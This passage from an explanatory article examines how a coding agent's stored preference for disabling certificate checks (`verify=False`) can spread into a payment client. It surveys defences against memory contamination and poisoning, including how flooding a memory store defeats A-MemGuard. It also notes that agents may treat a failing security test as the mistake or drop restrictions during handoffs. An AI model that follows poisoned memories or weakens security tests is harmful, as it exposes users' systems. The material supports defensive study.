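- With four checks instead of two, the agents opened the critical record in 88.7% of episodes, up from 17.0%.

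The sentence about limits probably wouldn't lead an agent to check the certificate preference, because that entry permits something rather than prohibits it. A rule to check any entry that switches off a safeguard might, but Nakayashiki didn't test one. The agents were also making business decisions, not writing code. A coding agent can usually make more than two checks, though it may have far more than six entries to choose from.

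### Comparing entries and labelling them

An agent that retrieves several entries can compare them. A-MemGuard works out how the agent would reason from each entry separately, flags entries that lead to different reasoning from most of the others, and keeps the flagged cases as lessons. This needs several independent entries on the same subject, and the version in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check when there is only one. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard works against a small number of false entries but fails when an attacker floods the store with consistent ones, because they then form the majority.

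*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks while reducing throughput by about 15%. These figures need some caution, because the survey describes A-MemGuard as a check before storage, while *MEMSAD* describes it as a check after retrieval. The comparison could fail in both ways on the certificate preference. At first, the preference may be the only entry about certificates, and later the agent's own sessions and rules may agree with it.

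A simpler idea is to label doubtful entries and leave the decision to the agent. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tried this on small sets of hand-written cases. When a memory was labeled "unverified", some models escalated decisions that they should have made themselves. A Haiku model did this in 74% of cases, while one Qwen model never did. A stronger instruction to distrust the memory made every model escalate everything, including decisions based on good memories. In a simple running total, the model used the number despite the label.

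Giving the agent a second source to check its memory against worked better. In one scenario, an agent's memory recorded that a user had administrator access, while the company directory listed the user as a viewer. Once the agent could look in the directory, it could tell good memories from bad ones. A coding agent can often check its memories against the repository, but the repository may not show whether a certificate check is needed.

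Labels can also restrict what an agent may do with an entry. *Ground Truth First* (2026) released a memory library that never lets an agent assert a fact supported only by third-party text. If the fact appears at all, the library marks it off as an unverified claim. A summary that mixes sources gets the trust level of its least trusted source, so a doubtful claim doesn't gain authority when the agent rewrites it. A developer's own preference would pass this check too.

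Warnings also had a large effect in a vendor's tests. Shub Argha of Arcade.dev reports in a talk abstract that warning an agent that stored context was written by another agent and might be stale cut one class of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. Argha doesn't define the class or give a sample size in the abstract, and acknowledges that other attacks still work. In a post promoting the talk, AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, calls the result a large improvement but "a terrible security boundary", and a 33.3% rate is far too high for an agent that can change a production system.

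### Checking the code, the memory and the action

Checks on the finished code don't depend on finding the bad entry. Ordinary functional tests are not enough, as the GIF reader that passed every test and crashed on a zero-width image illustrates. A security test has to try the dangerous case. For the payment client, it could look like this:

```python
def test_rejects_untrusted_certificate(self_signed_server):
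    with pytest.raises(requests.exceptions.SSLError):
        PaymentClient(self_signed_server.url).charge(100)
```

The test starts a server with a self-signed certificate and passes only if the client refuses to connect. With `verify=False`, the connection succeeds and the test fails. Someone has to think of writing this test, and it covers only the client it calls. An agent that follows the preference might also treat the failing test as the mistake, so a person should approve any change to the test.

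Static analysis looks for known patterns without running the program. Bandit, an open-source scanner for Python, has a rule for requests made with `verify=False`. A scanner can check every file in seconds and applies the same rules whatever the developer prefers. But a rule that looks for this argument may miss a client that takes the same setting from a configuration file. A team may also have set the scanner to ignore the warning in its test code, and the agent could copy that exception along with the setting.

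Human review covers more kinds of mistake, but less reliably. In the study described earlier, most of the exposed secrets in agents' pull requests went unflagged, although the study had no comparison with unreviewed code. Reviewers also can't rely on the agent to mention that a stored preference shaped its code. Chen and colleagues recommend that assistants show users which entries they retrieved each time. A reviewer who saw "prefers `verify=False`" next to the payment client would know to check the client for that setting.

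The memory needs review too. A reviewer who rejects the payment client but leaves the preference in place will probably see the same mistake again. Copilot Memory has been on by default for individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), so some developers may not realise they have entries to review. Repository owners can inspect and delete a repository's memories in its settings. Microsoft notes that preferences are tied to the user's account, so the developer would have to check those herself.

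Chen and colleagues also suggest separate memory banks for different projects. A preference recorded for a throwaway prototype would then not affect a payment system, unless both are in the same project.

The OWASP post recommends scrutinizing memory as closely as credentials and other sensitive controls, but this is advice rather than a measured result. Cisco's attack on Claude Code also shows that approval can fail, since the developer had approved the malicious package.

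Approval is most useful before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or releasing code to customers. The harness should enforce it, because a rule in memory can weaken as agents summarise it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested handoffs in which one agent passes another a task and a restriction that should stop the work. None of 120 handoffs lost the restriction when the second agent received it directly, but a model that audited the handoffs found a loss in 28.3% of 120 cases when the message put a deadline before the restriction. The paper also tested messages that use a past approval in place of a current one, a mistake that an agent with memory could easily make.

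### The certificate preference at each check

No trial tested the certificate preference against all of these checks, so some answers in this table are judgements based on how each check works.

| Check | Would it stop `verify=False` in the payment client? |
|---|---|
| Safety filter before storage | Probably. The preference names an insecure pattern, like the entries in the trial. |
| Filter for unusual entries | Probably not. It looks like an ordinary preference. |
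| General request for secure code | Sometimes. The request reduced vulnerabilities but left many. |
| Deletion by use or usefulness | No. The agent uses the entry often, and its tasks succeed. |
| Deletion by source | No. The entry came from the developer. |
| Lineage records | Not by themselves. They help find descendants once someone has found the entry. |
| Copilot's citation check | Not for a preference. A fact would fail the check once the debugging line was gone. |
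| Looking up the original conversation | Probably, if the agent looks and the conversation mentions the test server. |
| Comparison with other entries | Probably not. It may be the only entry on the subject, or the others may be its descendants. |
| "Unverified" label | Unreliable. The effect varies between models, and a user's own preference might not get the label. |
| Functional tests | No. The client works. |
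| Test with an untrusted certificate | Yes, if it covers this client. |
| Static analysis | Yes, if the argument appears in the code and nobody has silenced the rule. |
| Human review of the patch | Perhaps. The setting is visible, but neighbouring clients may have it too. |
| Human review of memory | Perhaps. The reviewer has to know that the exception was temporary. |
| Approval before release | Only if the person approving it sees the setting. |

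The safety filter is the only check here that would probably keep the preference out of memory. The most dependable checks run after the agent has written the client, and they leave the preference in memory. If a scanner rejects the payment client, the agent can correct the line that disables verification and still disable it in the next client it writes, perhaps in a repository with no scanner. The developer therefore also has to delete the preference, look for rules and session records that came from it, and search the existing code for other clients with the same setting.
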